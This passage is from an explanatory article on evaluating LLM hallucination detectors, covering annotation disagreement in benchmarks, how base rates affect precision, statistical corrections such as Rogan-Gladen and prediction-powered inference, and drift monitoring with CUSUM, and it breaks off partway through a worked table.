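AUROC also leaves the threshold open. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector's scores for hallucinated and sound responses follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then determines how many errors the detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms:

| AUROC | Hallucinations caught if 5% of sound responses are flagged | Sound responses flagged if 95% of hallucinations are caught |
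|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.84 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.91 | 60% | 40% |

Under this assumption, even the best probes on HaluBench would miss 40% of hallucinations if the shop could tolerate rejecting one sound reply in twenty. Real scores rarely follow such regular curves, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the strict thresholds that a customer service system needs. The shop would therefore have to choose its threshold using labelled replies from its own chatbot.

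## Studies of how people label errors

Benchmarks such as RAGTruth and SHAM-Bench compare a detector's verdicts with human labels. If a label is wrong, a detector that judges the response correctly is marked wrong. The shop would have the same problem if its staff labelled a few hundred chatbot replies to choose a threshold.

### Who makes the labels

Niu and colleagues hired RAGTruth's annotators from a professional vendor at $25 an hour and required a degree in English, communications or a related field. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 11 graduate students and machine learning engineers, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. For Mu-SHROOM, which covers 14 languages, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that the same three people usually labelled every answer in a language, though English had about 11 annotators per answer.

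| | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Mu-SHROOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators see | The source and six models' responses | A passage and a summary; software highlights related sentences in the passage | A question, an answer and a Wikipedia page |
| They mark | Spans that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Spans that are or may be hallucinations, with reasons | The fewest characters that need changing |
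| Categories | Conflict or baseless information, each evident or subtle | Questionable, benign or unwanted | None |
| Annotators per response | Two | Two or three | At least three |
| If they disagree | A third review of large differences | Discussion, with no duty to agree | The dataset keeps all marks; a majority decides each character for the main score |
| Reported agreement | 91.8% on responses, 78.8% on spans | Alpha of 0.58 to 0.75 | Overlap of 0.49 (English) to 0.87 (Italian) |

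FaithBench sorts errors by how much a reader would mind them. A benign hallucination goes beyond the passage in a way readers accept, such as "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden". An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something neither supported nor factual. The "questionable" category covers cases on which people may reasonably disagree, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

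The three agreement figures are on different scales. RAGTruth reports a plain percentage, which includes agreement that would occur by chance. About 43% of its responses contain a hallucination, so two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time. Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A similar correction turns RAGTruth's 91.8% into roughly 0.83.

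After discussion among annotators, FaithBench's alpha was 0.75 for the clear categories alone (consistent and unwanted) and 0.58 when benign cases counted as consistent and questionable ones formed a third class. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The summaries were also unusually hard to label, because Bao and colleagues chose ones on which automatic detectors disagreed.

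Mu-SHROOM's agreement score is the share of characters marked by at least one annotator that the average annotator also marked. A stray mark by one person lowers the score, so languages with many annotators tend to score lower. Vázquez and colleagues found that agreement in English, Spanish and Chinese rose when they sampled smaller groups of annotators, but this did not explain all of the gap with the other languages.

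### Unclear boundaries

Belikova and Rykov reanalysed the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which has 154 responses and 1,665 sets of marks, each by one annotator on one response. They scored each annotator in turn as if that person were a detector, using as the reference the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked. The average F1 was 0.288 for exact spans and 0.653 for characters.

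The refund chatbot's false sentence, "That includes sale items", shows how the two metrics come apart. Suppose one annotator marks "includes" and another marks "includes sale items". Both have noticed the same error. Exact-span F1 gives credit only if a span starts and ends in the same place, so it is 0. Character F1 counts the characters they share. The first mark has 8 characters, the second has 19, and they have 8 in common:

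$$F_1=\frac{2\times 8}{8+19}\approx 0.59$$

A detector with an exact-span F1 of 0.3 on this dataset would therefore match the consensus about as well as a typical annotator does, even though the score looks low.

Span boundaries explain only part of the disagreement. Belikova and Rykov counted 6,280 pairs in which both annotators marked text but chose different spans. In 22% of these, one annotator's spans lay inside the other's, as in the example. The remaining pairs include partial overlaps, different numbers of spans and marks on entirely different text.

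Better guidelines can reduce this kind of disagreement, but Mu-SHROOM already had a rule about boundaries, which was to mark "the fewest characters". Taken literally, this would select only the "in" of "includes", since changing it to "ex" would make the sentence true. Few people would mark just those two letters, so annotators have to decide how literally to read the rule. An instruction to mark whole sentences would be easier to follow but would locate errors less precisely. Experts have no particular advantage in deciding where an error ends.

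Labels from several annotators show the range of plausible boundaries, which a metric can then allow for. Belikova and Rykov propose one that gives full credit to any mark inside a reference span. When they widened the reference to include everything that any other annotator had marked, this score rose from 0.410 to 0.750, while exact-span F1 fell to 0.071. Their tests also confirmed that marking a single character in each reference span earns a perfect score, so they recommend reporting the metric together with a measure of overlap. A shop that only wants to block bad replies can ignore boundaries, because both marks in the example lead to the same verdict.

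### Unclear standards

Annotators can also disagree about whether a difference between a sentence and its source matters, even when they agree on what both say. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues chose a strict rule under which annotators marked any information that was missing from the source, even if it was probably true. Annotators also tagged the probably true cases so that users could apply a looser rule. The tag covers 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in answers to questions.

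A second tag covers blank fields in the records about restaurants and bars. If a record has no value for outdoor seating and the model writes that there is none, RAGTruth counts this as an evident error. Such cases make up 59% of the spans marked in GPT-4's descriptions, so anyone who considers it harmless to read a blank as "no" would discard most of GPT-4's recorded errors on that task.

The standard for what counts as a hallucination can also change how models compare. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain an unwanted hallucination. The figure rises to 62% with questionable cases included, and to 84% with benign ones, which readers would accept, included as well. The model then drops from fourth place among ten to joint seventh, mostly because it made so many benign additions.

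Guidelines can settle whether responses may include background knowledge, such as the remark about banks, but the resulting labels suit only organisations that want the same rule.

Fair inference is harder to write rules for because it is a matter of degree. One FaithBench passage reports that 23% of a university's students are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. A summary that calls the student body diverse counts as a benign hallucination, but another annotator could reasonably call it correct. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial workflows, had the same difficulty when comparing an LLM judge with human annotators. In 32 cases, both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. The study concludes that two qualified reviewers may legitimately disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a faulty inference.

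Experts still disagree in this way, and taking a majority vote hides the disagreement. Keeping all the labels at least records which cases people dispute. Mu-SHROOM uses all the labels for a second score, which compares the probability that a detector gives each character with the share of annotators who marked that character.

### Missed errors

Annotators sometimes overlook errors that they would acknowledge if someone pointed them out. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for such errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, who judged each answer section by section. They were unanimous on 77% of the sections that made factual claims, but they unanimously found an error in only six of those sections. They disagreed on another 402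 sections.

GPT-5 then searched the same answers and flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had reported an error. Cecil and Freedman sent these for adjudication, along with the 402 disputed sections and 43 others. Of the 43, 35 were sections in which they expected an error, because they had designed the prompt to produce one, but nobody had found it. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed all 834 sections:

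| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with a confirmed error | 703 | 629 |
| Confirmed errors that GPT-5 had missed | 173 | 115 |
| GPT-5's flags that they rejected | 62 | 78 |

The medical experts rejected only 62 of GPT-5's flags in total, so they must have confirmed at least 327 of the 389 that only GPT-5 had raised. But GPT-5 had also missed about a quarter of the errors they confirmed, so neither the people nor GPT-5 would have produced a complete set of labels on their own.

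These counts are less certain than they look because the adjudicators saw almost only sections that somebody had already suspected, and they read the earlier comments before finishing. Nobody measured how often they would have "confirmed" an error in sections that nobody had suspected. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all their verdicts were "error", so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The first annotators probably missed many errors, but the exact number depends on who reviews the sections.

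Clearer guidelines do little to help annotators catch errors they overlook. Experts help when spotting an error takes specialist knowledge, but Bao and colleagues concluded from their first round that even experienced annotators miss hallucinations. Extra annotators help only if their labels are combined in the right way. If each of three people independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person. When annotators disagree because some of them missed the error, it is better to collect every flag and have somebody check each one.

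In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked some of the labels in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people reviewed cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label were not unanimous, 41 from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. They agreed in 43 of 44 cases where the models reported an error that the label lacked, and in 27 of 40 where the models found no error in a summary labeled as hallucinated.

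However, the procedure favoured the models. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, who read the models' explanations before deciding. If they could not agree, a vote that included each model settled the case. Some of the overturned labels may also reflect a strict standard rather than a mistake, because a SummEval summary counts as hallucinated if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency.

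Annotators may also mark text that contains no error. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 human-marked spans in SHAM-Bench that GPT-5-mini missed. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling errors, which would be 16% of all the human marks. This is weak evidence, because no person checked the sorting and the category includes duplicates and stray fragments as well as correct text marked as wrong.

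### Does human disagreement limit measurable accuracy?

An experiment can show a detector to be more than 80% accurate even if two people agree on only 80% of responses. The detector's score usually depends on a consensus of several people, and a detector can match that consensus better than any one of them does. In Belikova and Rykov's analysis, the average annotator's marks had an overlap of 0.56 with the majority of the other annotators. The best system in the English Mu-SHROOM competition reached 0.65 on the same measure, against a majority of all the annotators.

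Low scores on a disputed dataset may also have little to do with the disputes. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on FaithBench had a balanced accuracy of 58%, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% for a later judge on an enlarged version. In Mu-SHROOM, systems did somewhat better on answers where annotators agreed more, but the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.37, depending on the language.

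Wrong labels limit how accurately a benchmark can measure detectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination and the annotators find 70 of them. If a perfect detector flags all 100, 30 of those flags are counted as false alarms, and its measured precision is 70%. A worse detector that misses the same 30 errors as the annotators gets a perfect score. This is a particular concern when the same annotators label both the detector's training data and its test data, as in RAGTruth.

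Correcting the labels raises this limit. After the review by Atasoy and colleagues, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The claim that detectors can find errors people overlook is therefore well supported, even allowing for the favourable procedure. But a review of disputed cases cannot reveal errors that the annotators and the models all missed. It also favours the detectors used to select the cases, because reviewers don't check cases that only other detectors would flag. Neither study reviewed a random sample of the responses that the annotators and models had all passed, which would address both problems.

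Reviewing a label can't correct it when annotators disagree about standards, because no one has overlooked a fact. If half of the shop's annotators accept the remark about banks and half reject it, any detector that gives one verdict will disagree with half of them. The shop has to choose a rule before it can measure accuracy on such replies.

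## What statistics can recover from an imperfect detector

Suppose the shop's chatbot now gives 10,000 responses a day, of which 2% are hallucinated. The shop has decided what counts as an error, and it runs a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on every response. On an average day the counts are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
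| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Precision is 160 in 650, or about 25%, so three flags in four are false alarms. Sound responses outnumber hallucinated ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than a high success rate on hallucinated ones. If $r$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{sr}{sr+(1-c)(1-r)}$$

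The same detector would have a precision of 94% on a benchmark where half of the responses are hallucinated, but 14% if 1% of responses were hallucinated.

### Blocking and reviewing

If the software blocks every flagged response, the share of delivered responses that are hallucinated falls from 2% to 0.4% (40 in 9,350). But it also blocks correct answers to 490 customers a day. This may be acceptable if the software instead gives them a link to the policy or transfers them to a member of staff, but not if it only refuses to answer.

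Such a detector is more useful for directing human review. A reviewer who reads only flagged responses finds an error in one of four, compared with one in 50 among responses picked at random. Reviewing 650 flagged responses at two minutes each still takes almost 22 hours a day, or about three full-time reviewers. They will not see the 40 errors the detector missed, which occur in about one of every 234 unflagged responses.

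The shop could send the flags to a second detector before anyone reads them. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 128 of the real hallucinations and only about 25 of the false alarms. Precision would rise to 84%, but the shop would miss 72 hallucinations a day instead of 40. Two detectors probably make mistakes on many of the same responses, so the real gain in precision would be smaller.

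Scientific peer review provides a real case of rare errors. For *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, with the papers under review. They found 20 genuine errors, a rate of 1.7%. People wrote these reviews, so the case is informative about low base rates but not about chatbots. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model found all 20 errors, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. The precision follows from these figures:

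$$0.221\times(1161-20)\approx 252,\qquad \frac{20}{20+252}\approx 7\%$$

When the researchers inspected 200 flags from a larger collection of reviews, they confirmed 11, or 5.5%, which is close to this figure.

A model trained on the same data had a precision of 87% on artificial errors. Its scores imply that about half of the reviews in that test contained an error and that its false-positive rate was about 13%. With that false-positive rate, precision on the real reviews would still be only about 12%, so most of the drop in precision comes from errors being rarer in the real reviews, not from the detector doing worse on real text.

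Low precision isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as a judge, found 17 of the 20 errors with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms, for a precision of about 85%. With so few errors, the difference between finding 17 and finding all 20 could be chance, and a detector that finds 20 out of 20 may have a true sensitivity as low as 83%. But the difference between 3 false alarms and the fine-tuned model's 252 is too large to be chance. Lin and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned model as a first screen, which leaves 272 reviews for a person or a stronger model to check.

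### Choosing a threshold by cost

To choose a threshold, the shop needs to decide how bad a false alarm and a missed hallucination are. Let one blocked sound response cost one unit. A missed hallucination might cost 5 units if it concerns opening hours and 100 if it promises a refund. Suppose again that the scores for hallucinated and sound responses follow normal distributions with the same spread. The shop could then choose among these thresholds:

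| Specificity at threshold | False alarms | Missed | Cost if a miss costs 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 98 | 87 | 533 | 1,838 | 8,798 |
| 95% | 490 | 40 | 690 | 1,290 | 4,490 |
| 80% | 1,960 | 10 | 2,010 | 2,160 | 2,960 |

Each column has a different best threshold. At the threshold with 80% specificity, more than 90% of flags are false alarms, but this threshold is still the best one if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

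The best threshold also depends on the base rate. An operator whose chatbot starts to hallucinate less often should make its detector less sensitive. If hallucinations fell to 0.5% of responses and a miss still counted as a loss of 20 units, the 99% setting would produce a smaller loss than the 95% setting (about 536 units against 698).

If the detector gives a calibrated probability $p$ that a response is hallucinated, there is a shortcut. With a miss costing $M$ units, flagging costs less on average whenever:

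$$p>\frac{1}{1+M}$$

For $M=20$, the shop should flag anything with a probability above about 5%. Most detector scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the shop would still need its own labelled responses.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

The shop may also want to know how often its chatbot hallucinates, which doesn't require knowing which responses are wrong. The raw flag rate is a poor answer, since it is 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. If the shop knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards. Flags come from hallucinated responses that the detector catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags, so the flag rate $f$ is:

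$$f=sr+(1-c)(1-r)=(1-c)+(s+c-1)r$$

Solving for $r$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$r=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.065+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.015}{0.75}=2\%$$

The correction shows that about 200 responses are hallucinated, but not which of the 650 flags are correct.

The flag rate also depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity when errors are rare. A ten-point drop in sensitivity, to 70%, would lower the flag rate by only 0.2 points, while a one-point drop in specificity would raise it by one point. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest make the same observation in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Their system uses an LLM to label a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the LLM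 wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. They publish the uncorrected rate while such errors are negligible, and apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the shop's case, the false-positive rate is 77% of the measured rate, so the raw figure would be useless.

A detector that classifies responses well can still measure a rate badly, because the error in the rate depends on how far mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, which F1 doesn't capture. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), Ravikumar checked whether titles recommended by language models existed in a shop's catalogue. He compared several automatic checks with 201 human judgements. A common text-matching rule had an F1 of 0.86, not far below the 0.90 of an LLM judge, but on toys it overstated the share of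 real titles by 28 points, while the judge was off by about one. The judge still made 24 mistakes over all the items, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they partly cancelled out.

### Correcting the average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the detector's average and subtracts its average error, which people measure on a small random sample. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If people label $m$ responses, with $\hat Y_j=1$ for those the detector flags and $Y_j=1$ for those that are really hallucinated, the estimate is:

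$$\hat r=f-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Suppose people label 1,000 of the day's responses and find 20 hallucinations, while the detector flags 65 of the same responses. The detector's rate of 6.5% is 4.5 percentage points too high on this sample, and subtracting that error gives 2%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the detector counts. If $\bar Y$ is the hallucination rate that people find in the sample and $f_{\text{lab}}$ is the detector's flag rate on the same sample, then:

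$$\hat r=\bar Y+\lambda(f-f_{\text{lab}})$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda=0$ it uses only the human labels. In between, it uses the detector's verdicts on the unlabelled responses to correct for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many or too few responses the detector flags.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen when both use the same random labels, and that PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. For the shop, with 1,000 labels and 9,000 unlabelled responses, their formulas give these approximate 95% margins around the true 2%:

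| Estimator | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.0 |
| PPI | ±1.5 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (0.22) | ±0.8 |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than the human labels alone. With three false alarms for every hallucination caught, the detector's verdicts add more noise than information, and even PPI++ barely improves on the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise warns that PPI can make estimates worse when predictions are inaccurate and that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice.

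*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and human labels. The judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The shop's detector has a $\rho^2$ of 0.18. The same detector would have a $\rho^2$ of 0.58 if half of the responses were hallucinated, so a good result on a balanced benchmark does not show whether PPI will save any labelling.

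Statistical correction works better for common errors. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 human labels, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%. The corrected estimates were much less biased than the raw ones, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with labels for 10% of the votes. PPI++ gave 90% intervals about 28 points wide on average, while Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide and so included most possible values. None of these tests covered a rate as low as 2%.

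For rare errors, the detector is more useful for deciding what people should read. If they label 500 flagged and 500 passed responses instead of 1,000 at random, they will find about 123 errors among the flagged ones and two among the passed ones. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives:

$$0.065\times\frac{123}{500}+0.935\times\frac{2}{500}\approx 2\%$$

The margin falls to about ±0.6 points, though this is rough because it depends on only two expected errors in the larger group. Pinterest's system similarly samples more heavily from posts with many views and high risk scores, then reweights the results so that the scores affect only which posts are chosen and are never used as labels.

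### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.75 for the shop's. The correction divides by $J$, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the other numbers. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) illustrate this in *Catching One in Five* with a judge that flags 10% of cases and has a sensitivity of about 20%. Varying the sensitivity by two points either way and the specificity between 95% and 100% gives estimates of the true rate from 29% to 56%.

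The most tempting mistake is to reuse error rates measured on another model. If the shop replaces the model behind its chatbot, it may want to save money by keeping its detector's old error rates. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, with two models that answered biology questions. The judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting with Rogan-Gladen and shared error rates made it appear 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49).

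Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, estimating it at about 15 points. It works better with weak judges because the optimal weight on the judge's labels shrinks towards zero as $J$ does, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with a confidence interval, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

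Judge scores can still need correction when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores too often show differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of this error was highest where agreement was "almost perfect".

### Too few labelled errors

A random sample of 100 responses from the shop contains two hallucinations on average, but 13% of such samples contain none, and sensitivity cannot be estimated from those. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, but this minimum helps little when errors are rare, because 15 random responses would contain no hallucination 74% of the time.

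The Rogan-Gladen correction can produce impossible rates when one labelled group is too small. In Ravikumar's study, only three of the labelled film titles were missing from the catalogue. The raw hallucination rates for films were 0.6% to 2.7%, but the corrected rates were below zero for three of the four models. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as his main result.

Uncertainty about the detector can also change a decision. Suppose the shop wants to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its hallucination rate is below 3%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable test in *Noisy but Valid*. It converts the 3% limit into a flag rate, here 7.25%, and subtracts a margin for chance. With a flag rate of 6.5%, the shop would pass if it knew its detector's error rates exactly, because the threshold would be 6.8%. If it estimated them from 1,000 human labels, the threshold would be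 6.0% and the shop would fail. It would just pass using only those labels, which include 20 hallucinations. Feng and colleagues prove that a detector improves such a test only if it is good enough, and they find that the test performs much better when the error rates are known than when they are estimated.

Restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range helps somewhat. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the range comes from the labels and narrows as they accumulate. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the method treated each level of judge confidence separately. The gains were largest with few labels. However, a range that excludes the true error rates introduces bias.

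Otherwise the shop needs more labels. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels without a detector. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the sample size when a detector is available. These reduce to the ordinary formulas when the detector is uninformative, and the shop's detector is nearly uninformative.

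### A flag rate near zero

A detector with a specificity of 95% should flag at least 5% of responses even if none are hallucinated. If the shop's flag rate were 4.5%, the correction would give a hallucination rate of $-0.7\%$. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the specificity is higher than the shop believes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. Zero is a possible rate, but a zero produced this way should not count as evidence that there are no errors.

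If the detector flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues encountered this with an ordering agent whose gate flagged no conversations, and they conclude that only independent human data can then bound the true rate. The sample can be small. If people read 300 random responses and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided they would have noticed an error.

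### Judge drift

Suppose the specificity of the shop's detector slips from 95% to 94%, while the chatbot and its true hallucination rate stay the same. The detector now flags 160 hallucinated and 588 sound responses, or about 7.5% of the traffic. The shop, unaware of the change, applies its old correction:

$$\frac{0.0748+0.95-1}{0.75}\approx 3.3\%$$

Hallucinations appear to have risen by two thirds, although the system has not changed. A real rise to 3.3% with the old specificity would produce the same flag rate, so the shop cannot distinguish the two cases using the flag rate alone. Drift can also hide a real rise. If specificity improved to 97% while the hallucination rate rose to 4.5%, the flag rate would stay at 6.5% and the shop would still report 2%.

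PPI has the same weakness if the human labels are old. With last month's sample, ordinary PPI would give 3.0%, and PPI++ with a weight of 0.22 would give 2.2%. PPI++ would also give 2.2% if the rate had really risen to 3.3%, because it relies mostly on labels from before the change, so its lower estimate here doesn't show that it is more robust.

If a new model or prompt behind the judge caused the slip, the shop can find out without new labels by running the current judge again on a fixed set of responses that people have already labelled. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such an "anchor set" to separate changes in the judge from changes in the chatbot, which cannot affect the old responses. Li found that replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge raised average scores for assistant responses by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a stricter prompt lowered most of them by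 0.04 to 0.15. These are quality scores, not specificities, but they suggest that a one-point slip would be small compared with the effects of real updates. Repeated checks need a test designed for the purpose, because a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed.

An anchor set cannot reveal drift caused by changes in the traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people can fall because users ask different things, even if the judge model stays the same. Suppose the detector's specificity is 96% on ordinary questions and 90% on questions about sale items. If a January sale doubles the share of sale questions from one sixth to one third, overall specificity falls from 95% to 94%, but the detector's verdicts on the anchor set don't change.

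People have to label recent responses to catch this. Dobi and colleagues treat any sudden rise as suspect until they have rerun the LLM on the same posts and experts have checked those that most influence the result. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that labels about 300 new items every week to check its judge. A random sample of that size would let the shop find large changes, but it would measure specificity only to within about 2.5 points. Measuring it to within one point takes about 1,800 labelled sound responses, and even a one-point error moves the shop's corrected hallucination rate by 1.3 points.

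## Aggregate drift signals compared with individual verdicts

The shop could track many daily statistics besides the flag rate, and most of them need no detector. Surface signals are statistics, such as average answer length, that don't measure whether answers are true. Verdict averages, such as the flag rate, combine a detector's judgements of individual responses, so they track hallucinations only as well as the detector does.

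The chatbot's logs would let the shop follow several surface signals:

- the topics of customers' questions, such as the share about sale items;
- embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists;
- the length of answers and the share of questions that the chatbot refuses to answer;
- the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens;
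- customers' ratings.

As the January sale showed, such signals can shift while every answer is correct. They can also stay the same while the answers get worse, because "You can return sale items" and "You can't return sale items" have the same topic and almost the same length. Ratings track correctness more closely, but a customer wrongly told that the shop will take back sale headphones will probably be pleased, and will discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the return. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests monitoring quantities more closely linked to errors, such as human corrections or the error rate within one group of users.

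### Comparing two periods

The simplest drift check compares a recent period with a reference period. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, monitoring tools have largely settled on two statistics for this. One of them, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, suits continuous quantities such as answer length. It compares the share of answers at or below each length in the two periods, and its statistic is the largest difference between those shares. For example, if the shares differ most at 50 words, with 60% of last month's answers at or below that length but only 45% of this week's, the statistic is 0.15.

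The Population Stability Index (PSI) suits categories such as topics. If category $i$ had a share $p_i$ of the reference period and has a share $q_i$ of the recent one, then:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

When sale questions grow from one sixth to one third of all questions, the population stability index (PSI) is about 0.15. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.1 as a moderate shift and values above 0.25 as a large one.

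Both statistics are sensitive to the amount of data. PSI can't be negative, so chance differences between the periods always push it up. With ten categories and 100 answers in each period, it averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed. This probably explains why *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which tested five drift detectors under continuous monitoring, found that PSI raised almost constant alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. In heavy traffic, the KS test detects differences that few operators would care about. With 10,000 answers in each period, a gap of two percentage points is already statistically significant.

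Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently each day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days ($1-0.95^{30}$). In Li's experiments, 16 of the 60 apparent detections by a common rolling test came before the change. Li instead used e-values, measures of evidence that an operator can check as often as they like without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

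### How long a rise in hallucinations takes to detect

Suppose the chatbot's hallucination rate rises from 2% to 3%. With the same detector as before (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity), the expected number of flags rises from 650 to 725 a day, or from 6.5% to 7.25% of responses. If the detector scores all 10,000 responses, the standard error of the daily flag rate, which measures its chance variation, is:

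$$\sqrt{\frac{0.065\times 0.935}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.25\text{ percentage points}$$

The rise of 0.75 points is therefore about three standard errors, so the shop may be able to detect it in a single day. If the shop sets its alarm at three standard errors above normal, it has about a 50% chance of catching the rise on the first day and gets a false alarm about once every two years. Lowering the alarm to two standard errors raises that chance to about 85%, but causes a false alarm about every six weeks.

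If the detector scores a random 1,000 responses a day, the standard error is 0.78 points and daily variation hides the rise. The shop needs about ten days to collect as much data as full scoring provides in one. An alarm that tests each day separately, with a limit of three standard errors, would take more than a month on average to detect the rise, because it ignores earlier data.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps that evidence. It updates a running total:

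$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's deviation from normal, measured in standard errors, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The total starts at zero, never falls below zero, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. A usual choice for $k$ is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, which is about 0.5 for the shop. With invented flag rates and $h=4$, the first eight days after the rise might go like this:

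| Day | Flag rate | $x_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0% | −0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 7.7% | 1.54 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 6.4% | −0.13 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 8.0% | 1.92 | 3.14 |
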